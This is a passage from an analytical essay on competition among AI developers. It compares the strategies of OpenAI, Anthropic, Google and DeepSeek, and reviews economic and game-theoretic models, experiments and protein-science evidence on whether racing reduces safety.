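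However, compute alone has not been enough. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, far more than OpenAI or Anthropic rented, yet in May 2026 it seemed to be behind both in models that carry out programming tasks. xAI built one of the world's largest data centres and ended up renting it to a competitor.

Skilled people are also less loyal to the leading company than Hoffman and Yeh's account suggests. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, recruited top researchers with enormous pay packages, although Meta was behind its competitors. Hiring them has not yet put Meta ahead.

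User data could work like a network effect if each person's use of a model improved it for everyone else. But whatever OpenAI learned from ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users did not stop Anthropic, which concentrated on business customers, from overtaking it in revenue.

Customers can also switch. Axios counted OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as leaders in turn between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, and OpenAI was catching up again by the end of April. Business customers were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could change suppliers. Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, also sells OpenAI's models. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It estimated that Anthropic's existing customers were spending about 40% more than a year earlier, even after allowing for those who left. But this was an outside estimate from a period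 when businesses were buying much more AI from every supplier, and customers who spend more with Anthropic each year could still be ready to leave it.

How long a lead stays valuable depends on how soon others can offer the same thing cheaply. Epoch AI looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

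The price of a given result falls fastest at the start, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter after two years. At the initial rate, a result that costs $100 when a model first achieves it costs about $12 six months later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level may be able to charge a premium briefly, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best models that anyone could run on a home computer's graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less, which also suggests that a company could hardly keep earning money from a fixed level of capability.

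These figures cover only the cost of running a model, not the cost of developing one. A rival still has to train a model as good before it can sell it cheaply. Commenting on the same Epoch AI research, the economist Alex Tabarrok adds that the leaders' own models are getting cheaper as well as better, which makes open models less of a threat than they appear (Tabarrok (2026), *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*).

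The prices customers pay have also fallen much more slowly than 13-fold. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 posted prices and adjusted them for model quality. The adjusted price fell by about half in a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, since newer models work through problems at greater length and use more tokens. The two findings are compatible because customers can get last year's performance for very little, but many prefer to spend the savings on this year's.

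A developer can profit from a lead only while it keeps that lead, which is a much weaker advantage than a network effect like Airbnb's. The developer therefore has an incentive to keep moving fast, with very little reason to expect that it can slow down later.

### O'Reilly's argument about capital

In *AI Has an Uber Problem*, O'Reilly (2024) extends to AI his complaint that investors choose winners before customers can. He compares Silicon Valley's investors to central planners. His starting point is the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no single person has all the knowledge an economy needs, and that markets draw on what many people know separately. A few investors' judgement replaces that knowledge, and the stock market may not correct their mistakes for years, because a company that can raise enough money privately can put off going public.

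His main example is again ride-hailing. He argues that in a healthier market, many startups would have spent much longer trying out different prices, business models and ways of paying drivers. Instead, the market narrowed to Uber and Lyft, which became profitable only after they raised prices steeply.

He expected AI to go the same way. Investors who put in billions want a hundredfold return, which a company can hardly deliver without dominating its market. He saw OpenAI moving quickly into image generation, programming and other profitable uses that dozens or hundreds of smaller companies might otherwise have explored. Microsoft, Amazon and Google were financing the leading developers, and he shared the worry that these partnerships would do what buying up a young competitor used to do. A few winners would emerge early, and the period of experimentation would be shorter and poorer. (Investors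 may also influence which methods researchers try, which is a separate matter from which companies survive.)

O'Reilly makes an exception that could cover AI. Tesla and SpaceX needed a great deal of capital to build factories, batteries and rockets, and he considers it proper to use capital to cover the hard costs of creating something new until the business can support itself. The exception doesn't cover Uber, which relied on satellites and smartphones that others had already paid for. AI developers do have hard costs. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expected to have more than ten in 2027. If it reached 12, the added capacity would have required an investment of about $380 billion at that cost. O'Reilly accepts that training large models is expensive, but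 he worries about the returns that investors will demand for funding it.

Whether the exception applies depends on what developers spend investors' money on. Anthropic's revenue was twice its compute costs in the second quarter of 2026, so investors were not subsidizing its customers' usage as Uber's investors subsidized rides, although it may have sold some products at a loss. OpenAI's case is harder to judge. It probably spends more on compute than it earns, but part of that compute goes into research and training, which are hard costs in O'Reilly's sense.

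The exception fits data centres better than it fits models. A car factory can produce cars for many years, so the company can pay off its cost gradually, but a model loses most of its price advantage within months, and the developer then has to train another. If hard costs recur this often, they may repeatedly delay the point at which the business can support itself.

His prediction has turned out about half right. Investors chose which companies could compete, but they failed to choose the winner, since Anthropic overtook OpenAI, which had the early lead. The $36 million that Google raised before going public would now pay for about a thousandth of a one-gigawatt data centre. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single private round in May 2026, and by the time ordinary investors saw its accounts, it had signed contracts worth $630 billion. Nearly half of its revenue comes through online marketplaces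 owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which compete with it.

In a later interview with Big Think, O'Reilly described almost the opposite danger. He said American developers had spread the idea that AI was a winner-takes-all race, while Chinese companies were building models nearly as good for much less. He warned that the Americans might end up selling a commodity and never recover their costs. The leaders seem unlikely to both crush their competitors and be unable to charge more than them. Because the lead has changed hands and AI capability has become cheaper, the second danger looks more likely, at least among companies that can afford to compete.

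### Four developers compared

OpenAI fits the blitzscaling label best. It has tripled its compute spending in a year, it has missed its own targets, and its finance chief has doubted whether it can pay for what it has ordered. It also has personal ties to Hoffman, the strategy's inventor. He was one of OpenAI's first donors, led the investment in its for-profit subsidiary through his family foundation, and sat on OpenAI's board until March 2023. Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, was a guest speaker in the blitzscaling class at Stanford in autumn 2015. He and his co-founders announced OpenAI that December.

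These ties show that Altman knew the idea and its author well, but not that he runs OpenAI by it. His talk to the class was about startups and their founders. Knowing the theory is not enough, as Hoffman's own AI company shows. He co-founded Inflection AI in 2022, and in March 2024 Microsoft, where he is a board member, hired most of Inflection's 70 employees and licensed its technology. Inflection then turned to selling AI to businesses.

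Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has described its approach as doing more with less. This was partly true. In 2024 and 2025 Anthropic's cloud computing bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's, and in May 2026 it earned about $14 million per employee, against OpenAI's $6.5 million. But a company can spend less than OpenAI and still be blitzscaling, and Anthropic was not putting efficiency first in early 2025, when it lost $1.80 per dollar of sales. Its premium-priced compute and $900 billion in commitments make Amodei's description hard to defend for late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Anthropic's compute spending as growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

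Google used to look like the exception because it could pay for AI out of its advertising profits. But by the third quarter of 2026 Alphabet's spending on equipment exceeded its cash from operations, and it had earlier announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Google could still be blitzscaling one product, as Tencent did with WeChat. Many of its data centres serve cloud customers whose demand it can forecast fairly well, so building them is fastscaling. Its spending on its own frontier models is closer to blitzscaling, but Alphabet's survival does not depend on the result.

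The Chinese open-weight developer DeepSeek fits the blitzscaling label least well. The hedge fund High-Flyer founded and financed it, so it did not begin by competing for venture capital. Many users run its published models on their own or rented computers, and DeepSeek does not have to subsidise that usage. The best model that anyone could download in October 2026 was far behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' index, so O'Reilly's remark that Chinese models come very close to the best is generous. Chinese developers may also be frugal partly because they cannot buy enough chips to choose a different strategy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one.

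OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore blitzscaling, Google is partly doing so, and the evidence does not show that DeepSeek is. All four train large language models in broadly the same way. Blitzscaling cannot be the only reason for this, because DeepSeek shows little sign of it.

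## Why competitors move faster than they would together choose

A company may hurry for reasons unrelated to its rivals, such as wanting revenue sooner. Rivalry matters when a company moves faster than it would like because a competitor might get there first. Formal models by economists and game theorists show the conditions under which competition would push developers past the speed they would choose together, but they cannot show that AI developers behave this way.

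### Races and other kinds of competition

In a race, unlike in ordinary competition, each competitor's speed lowers the others' prospects. Two bakeries on the same street compete, but both can make a living, whichever opened first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) write in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that in a technological race, the largest reward goes to the first company to develop the technology.

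Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, point out that a race may have no end, with companies competing indefinitely to stay ahead. AI developers today are closer to this situation, since their leads are profitable only while they last. Most formal models of races have a single prize at the end, so they fit a race to some decisive breakthrough better than rivalry over the next model release.

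Racing can also be good for everyone else. Companies in a price war would all be better off if they stopped, but their customers benefit from the lower prices. A race to develop something dangerous is different because speed can harm outsiders. If speed can also ruin the companies, they too would prefer to slow down together.

An arms race between states has a similar structure, but losing may be much worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes actors who treat the geopolitical loss from coming second as infinite, and so deploy the technology as if there were no risk, however large the possible catastrophe. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discuss, among other things, whether competition between the United States and China would upset the nuclear balance. A company that loses a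 race goes out of business at worst, and its government can make it slow down, but no higher authority can make two great powers do so.

### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first, so adding safety slows a team by the same amount. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

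A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. At an enmity of 0.4, it is only 40% as bad as a disaster, so the losing team still gets 0.6 (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*).

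Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. That would give it a payoff of almost s − Δ, because a winner's expected payoff equals its safety. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets 1 − e with probability s. So the follower holds back as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s

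which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader's own expected payoff is also s, so it wants to be as safe as it can, but any safety beyond Δ/e would tempt the follower to overtake. It therefore chooses exactly Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and there is an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5. To win, the follower would then have to cut its own safety to 0.3. Winning would be worth 0.3, the same as losing (0.6 × 0.5). If the leader chose a safety of 0.6 instead, the follower would get nearly 0.4 by overtaking and only 0.36 by holding back.

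If both teams were fully safe, the leader would still win by 0.2, and both would do better. The leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.5 to 1, and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.6. But they could not rely on each other to stay fully safe. If the leader did, the follower could cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and raise its expected payoff to almost 0.8.

More teams make this worse because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum. If the maximum is 0.5 and enmity is 1, their formula gives an average disaster risk of 83% with two teams and 92% with five. A higher maximum lowers the risk because skill then matters more than skimping on safety.

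They also found that teams take more risks when they know more. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if both know both, because teams that know they are close cut their safety. This result may not hold generally. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports that revealing capabilities usually reduced risk in a later model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. The exception was a highly rivalrous race that a developer could almost certainly win by cutting corners.

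Lower enmity makes the leader safer, and sharing the prize is one way to lower it. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, a promise by every competitor to give most of any enormous profits to good causes. The leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 shows the effect. If both teams pledge 90% of the prize, and each considers giving the money away 40% as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls to about 0.16 and the leader can be fully safe. Its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.64, even after the donations. The promise is hard to make credible, because a company that has just won such a prize may be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

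The numbers depend heavily on the assumption that every gain in safety reduces speed by the same amount. In the model, the race also happens only once, and teams cannot improve their capability or respond to each other during it. The formula is most useful for explaining why a close follower makes a leader less careful.

### The prize and the shared danger

When the follower in this model overtakes the leader, it takes the prize and also exposes the leader to greater danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats these as separate causes of racing, the contest for the prize and the hazard externality, which is the danger that one developer's speed creates for others.

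Gan's scenario covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each of three developers has its own compute, which doubles every six months. Each devotes 5% of its compute to safety research, chooses how much to use to make its AI more capable, and serves customers with the rest. A catastrophe at any of the three destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, they all keep their businesses, and one also wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. A developer that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, instead of one in three.

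Going slower gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability. In Gan's scenario, a year of their work cuts the danger at every later level by almost two-thirds. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that racing in general leaves less time for safety research at each level. But going slower also means that people spend more months living with AI that is already dangerous. If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time, delay would only make things worse, and Gan's developers would not slow down even under a common rule.

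These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Gan takes the 18-month length of a full-speed takeoff and its 75% probability of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also sets the strength of the contest so that racing developers choose to spend half their compute on capability research. He therefore assumes a fast race and uses the model to work out what could explain it.

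The explanation turns on how much safer one more month of delay has to make the industry before a developer will accept it. Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for all three to maximise their combined value, the only cost of waiting is that they get their money later. Gan puts that at 0.25% a month, so the rule accepts any delay that reduces cumulative hazard by more than that. (For small numbers, cumulative hazard is close to the probability of catastrophe.)

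A developer choosing alone counts only a third of the danger it adds, so it needs three times the reduction, 0.75%, to make up for the same cost. It would also lose ground in the contest. The full hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ is how much a month's head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers this comes to 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under the common rule.

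| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Racing without the hazard externality** | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| **Racing without the contest** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule, and the contest's share of that gap depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first cuts the risk to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the danger demands three times the safety gain in return for anything it gives up, including its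 chance of the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

The contest accounts for less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, so the hazard externality matters more. Below about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality would be enough to explain a race this fast. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10%, but he expects the probability to be higher in a full-speed takeoff than in general.

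The common rule's 69 months are hard to take literally. The developers would almost stop capability research for nearly six years while their compute grew almost three-thousandfold, and they would use 95% of it to serve customers, whose payments Gan leaves out of the calculation. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the best result would be 30 months and a 47% risk. But the rule maximises only the developers' own value, and counting the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else could justify going even slower.

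In Gan's scenario, each developer races harder when there are more of them. Going from two developers to four shortens the takeoff from nearly 28 months to under 15 and raises the risk from 53% to 81%. He assumes the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same as developers join, so each is responsible for a smaller part of it. If each newcomer adds its own danger instead, individual developers may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculates, from one developer to five.

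In Gan's model, developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published every finding immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also advance all the others, bringing forward the benefits and the danger in the same proportion, so the developer would have no reason to discount the danger. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, which restores part of the contest. Foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

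One developer slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three slows to the rule's pace, the other two cut their research from 50% to 35% of compute, and the risk falls to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction that would result if all three followed the rule.

Spending more on safety also reduces risk less when developers are free to race. If all three had to spend 25% of their compute on safety instead of 5%, they would put the rest into capability research, and the risk would fall only to 53.6%. With the same safety spending and a common rule, it would fall to 4.1%. The White House Accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

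### Whether danger makes rivals hold back

Competition can make developers reckless even when their risks endanger only themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) describes a game by Han and colleagues in which two developers go through many rounds of development. In each round, a developer either pays for safety precautions or skips them and goes faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, which the two share if they tie. A developer that skips precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything, but a careful rival keeps what it has earned.

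Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but carries a 50% chance of disaster, and the prize is so large that other earnings are negligible. Two careful developers each earn 50 a year on average. If only one is careless, it expects 75 a year because it wins the whole prize sooner, and the careful one gets nothing. If both are careless, each expects 37.5. Each developer therefore expects to earn more by being careless, whatever its rival does, even though both would earn more if both were careful.

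This conflict arises only in a middle range of danger. If the chance of disaster is below one in three, two careless developers do better than two careful ones, because the extra speed is worth the risk. Above about 78%, a developer can expect to do better by being careful, even if it has no idea what its rival will do. For any speed advantage s, the range runs from 1 − 1/s to 1 − 1/(3s), so the larger the advantage, the greater the danger must be before developers choose to be careful.

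Han and colleagues' results change when the prize is far off and developers depend on what they earn along the way. Developers may then take precautions that the low risk does not justify, and a regulator might have to encourage faster innovation. Cimpeanu and colleagues add that safety also depends on who competes with whom. In their simulations, developers behaved more safely when a few of them had many more connections than the rest, but arranging equally connected developers on a grid made almost no difference.

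In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

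For example, suppose AGI would be worth 100 to the firm that built it safely, a catastrophe would be worth −150 to every firm, and the two outcomes were equally likely. Building AGI would then be worth −25 on average, and a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival would build it instead, with the same risk, staying out would be worth −75 on average, so the firm would do better to build it. This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology, ask for regulation and keep building it.

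Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can get its rivals to slow down by credibly committing to invest more in safety and move more cautiously. Gan is less hopeful. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with their existing businesses, but speed up if it is small.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find more room for restraint because the two firms in their model can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm can at full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means that the firms advance no faster than safety knowledge does.

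Whether firms race or keep to the pace of safety knowledge depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of that knowledge. If the hazard is low, two level firms cannot keep pacing for ever, because either could gain by racing. If it is high, pacing can last, and racing no matter what the other does no longer makes sense for either firm. At hazard levels in between, both pacing and racing are stable. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, their formulas give each firm a payoff of 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, measured against their profits at the start. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340. Each firm therefore does best by racing if it expects the other to race no matter what, even though both would prefer to pace.

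When the hazard is low, however, both firms earn more if both race than if both pace for ever, so they are not moving faster than they would together choose. They may still be moving too fast for everyone else, since Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits the firms would lose in a disaster.

In this model, faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, while impatience and secrecy make it harder. If a firm can develop an AI model internally for some months before its rival finds out, it can build a lead that the rival's response will not erase. At intermediate levels of hazard, pacing therefore survives only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it.

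Their result can be reconciled with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams take more risks when they know more, because the information has different uses in the two models. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so if they know a rival is close, they can only respond by cutting safety to beat it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use the information to catch up with a rival that pulls ahead, and this prospect helps deter both firms from trying to do so. AI developers release models repeatedly and respond to each other's releases, so the case for openness is more relevant to them, at least until one is close to a decisive lead.

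### When competition need not reduce safety

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, but they do not usually skip safety tests to do so. Askell and colleagues think this is because companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their own failures. Courts can hold a company liable for harm, and regulators can fine it or keep its product off the market. Customers who value safety and can tell which products are safe pay less for the others, and a company with a bad reputation loses sales for years. When these pressures are strong enough, companies can compete hard without cutting safety below an acceptable level.

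Each of these pressures is weaker for AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and its developer may not know either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. A company cannot pay more in damages than it has, so liability gives it little extra reason to avoid a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over. Regulators may be too slow if the technology changes quickly, or may write bad rules because they do not understand it.

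Even perfect liability would not end a race. In Gan's scenario, making each developer count all the danger its research adds removes the hazard externality and lowers the risk from 75% to 33%, but developers still compete for the prize. Askell and colleagues accept that this competition may also be weak, because companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in many industries they have done better than the pioneers. If being first is worth little, a company in any of these models has little reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

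Where being first does matter, companies may still cooperate on safety while competing on their products. Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that the other company will cooperate, a large gain if both do, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that exploits the other's cooperation, and a bad outcome if neither cooperates.

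Suppose two companies each get 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 8. Being careful is the better choice only for a company that thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. A fine of 2 for carelessness, whatever the rival does, lowers that threshold to one-third. If a careless company got 12 instead of 8 when its rival was careful, no amount of trust would make being careful the better choice without a fine larger than 2, at least if the companies met only once. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to cooperate, because each can punish the other later.

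### When cheaper compute helps

It seems natural that cheaper compute would make a race more dangerous, since it lets everyone go faster. Jensen and colleagues show that this is not always so, because developers also use compute to make their systems safe. In their model, a developer's performance is p = BX<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>, where X<sub>p</sub> is the compute it spends on performance, and its odds of avoiding a disaster are

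s = AX<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup>p<sup>−θ</sup>

where X<sub>s</sub> is the compute it spends on safety. A and B are constants, α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance, and θ measures how much harder a better-performing system is to make safe.

If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2<sup>α − θβ</sup>. Cheaper compute therefore makes identical developers safer when θ is less than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5. Doubling both kinds of spending then improves the odds by about 19% if θ is 0.5, but worsens them by about 16% if θ is 1.5. Nobody has good measurements of θ for the most advanced systems, so we can't tell from the model whether the recent surge in spending on compute has made AI more or less safe. The effect on safety is also mixed in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Giving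 each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in their model, but it can also make AGI safer, especially when there are few firms.

Making compute very cheap for only one developer can improve safety even when making it cheaper for everyone would not. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy puts the favoured developer so far ahead that its rivals can hardly compete, which lets it put its resources into safety. A smaller subsidy may backfire if it goes to a developer that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rival. The rival may cut corners to keep up, and the extra care at one company may not make up for the extra risk at the other.

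Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of values and reported the patterns that held throughout, but they did not prove these results in general. Their case for a large subsidy also depends on a prize of fixed size. A developer that could earn more by improving its system further would have a reason to spend the cheap compute on performance even with no serious rivals left.

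## Evidence on whether racing makes people less careful

Models of races assume that competitors will be less careful if it helps them win. Experiments and records of real races can show whether people do this and to what extent.

### A simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to play a company racing to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round, for an average of nine. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied won 50 each. Players also earned points in each round: one each if both chose safe,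 two each if both chose unsafe, and 2.4 for the unsafe player and 0.6 for the safe one if they differed.

Only players who won or tied risked a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. Each unsafe choice made a setback more likely. The chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who was always unsafe, and half that for a player who was unsafe half the time.

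These rules give the following average winnings, in points, if each player makes the same choice throughout a nine-round race:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| **60%** | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| **90%** | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum chance of a setback is 10%, being unsafe earns more points on average whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player does best by matching the rival. But players could also mix safe and unsafe moves. Against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to win the whole prize by half a step. Even when the maximum is 90%, that one move carries only a 10% chance of a setback and raises the player's expected score from 59 points to 99. So players in every group had good reason to take some risk.

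Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be safer with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, and that attitudes to risk would influence how often players chose unsafe development. But players in both groups chose unsafe development about 56% of the time, and their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, did not predict how they raced.

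The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved. Its members acted unsafely 64% of the time, but they took part later, and about 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the groups no longer differ significantly.

The findings that gave the paper its title come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 choices by 338 players. The stronger finding is the link between a player's choice and the rival's last move. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. For example, a player who chose the unsafe option half the time after a rival's safe move would choose it about 70% of the time after an unsafe one.

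The evidence about falling behind is much weaker. Players who were behind tended to be less safe mainly after both players had chosen safe, and this result was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first choice. When a player had just been unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly reversed, with players who were ahead taking more risk. In a separate analysis, which allowed for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, the links to the rival's last move and to falling behind both fell just short of statistical significance.

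Players who fell behind may also have made unsafe moves out of calculation rather than fear. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who seemed likely to lose risked little by making another unsafe move and might catch up.

A bigger problem is that everyone in the experiment was racing. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but not the rivalry, so there is no group without a rival for comparison. Players also risked only their own money, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm rivals and the public. People might take more risk when others bear part of the harm, or they might be more careful with other people's lives than with £2 of their own, but the experiment didn't test this.

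### Scientists racing to publish

Biologists who work out the shapes of proteins compete in real races, because the first team to publish gets most of the credit. Much of the harm from careless work falls on other people. The biologists grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays through it and fit a model to the resulting pattern. Journals require them to deposit the result in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication.

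In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) used the archive to measure both competition and quality for 20,434 newly solved structures. They counted two teams as racing if one had already deposited its structure when the other's near-identical structure became public. They measured quality by combining three standard measures: how fine a detail the X-ray data reveal, how well the model fits data the team set aside, and how many of the protein's bonds have implausible angles.

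They also estimated which proteins were most worth racing for by predicting how often others would cite each structure. The predictions used facts available beforehand, such as the organism a protein comes from and how many papers had already been written about it. They then compared structures near the top of this ranking (the 90th percentile) with those near the bottom (the 10th). About 6% of the least promising structures were in a race, and the share was almost 4 percentage points higher for the most promising. The most promising structures were finished about two and a half months sooner and were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

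Differences in difficulty seem to explain little of the gap in quality between work on important proteins and work on others. Adjusting for protein size, which predicts difficulty well, reduces the gap by only about a tenth. A gap of roughly 0.5 standard deviations also remains when Hill and Stein compare different projects by the same lead scientist, so it isn't just that careless scientists choose important proteins.

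Hill and Stein's best comparison is with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that had less reason to race. Their job is to map as wide a range of proteins as possible, and they wrote papers about only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. The quality of their structures also fell as proteins became more promising, but much less steeply, and they spent more time on promising proteins, not less. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two groups to competition, which by this measure lowers the quality of the most promising structures by 0.4 standard deviations relative to the least promising.

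This estimate could be too low, because the structural-genomics groups may have cared a little about being first. It could also be too high if they differed from the other groups in another way that mattered more for important proteins. On average, the structural-genomics groups worked on simpler and less studied proteins, although the two sets of proteins overlapped a good deal.

A more direct test gives a less clear result, because structures that were actually in a race were no worse than the others after adjusting for size. Hill and Stein explain that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, whether or not those rivals exist, so a record of actual races is a poor measure of the pressure they felt. They therefore compare human proteins, which attract more competition, with proteins from other organisms. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and the analysis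 links this to quality 0.2 standard deviations lower. That is a large drop in quality for such a small increase in racing, so either the count of races misses most of the competition or human proteins differ in some other way.

Hill and Stein's survey experiment avoids these problems by randomly assigning what each scientist read. It asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some read that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others that probably nobody was. Scientists with a rival said they would submit the paper after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. But they scored only 3.4% lower on planned checks, such as repeating key experiments. Scientists in other fields gave broadly similar answers. Respondents may have been reluctant to admit to cutting corners, and only about one in ten of the structural biologists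 contacted replied.

Later scientists recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Repeating the work was also expensive, because a better structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimated that solving a structure costs about $120,000 and counted between 19,000 and 55,000 repeats, depending on how strictly they defined a repeat. This gives a total cost of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion when they also varied the cost per structure.

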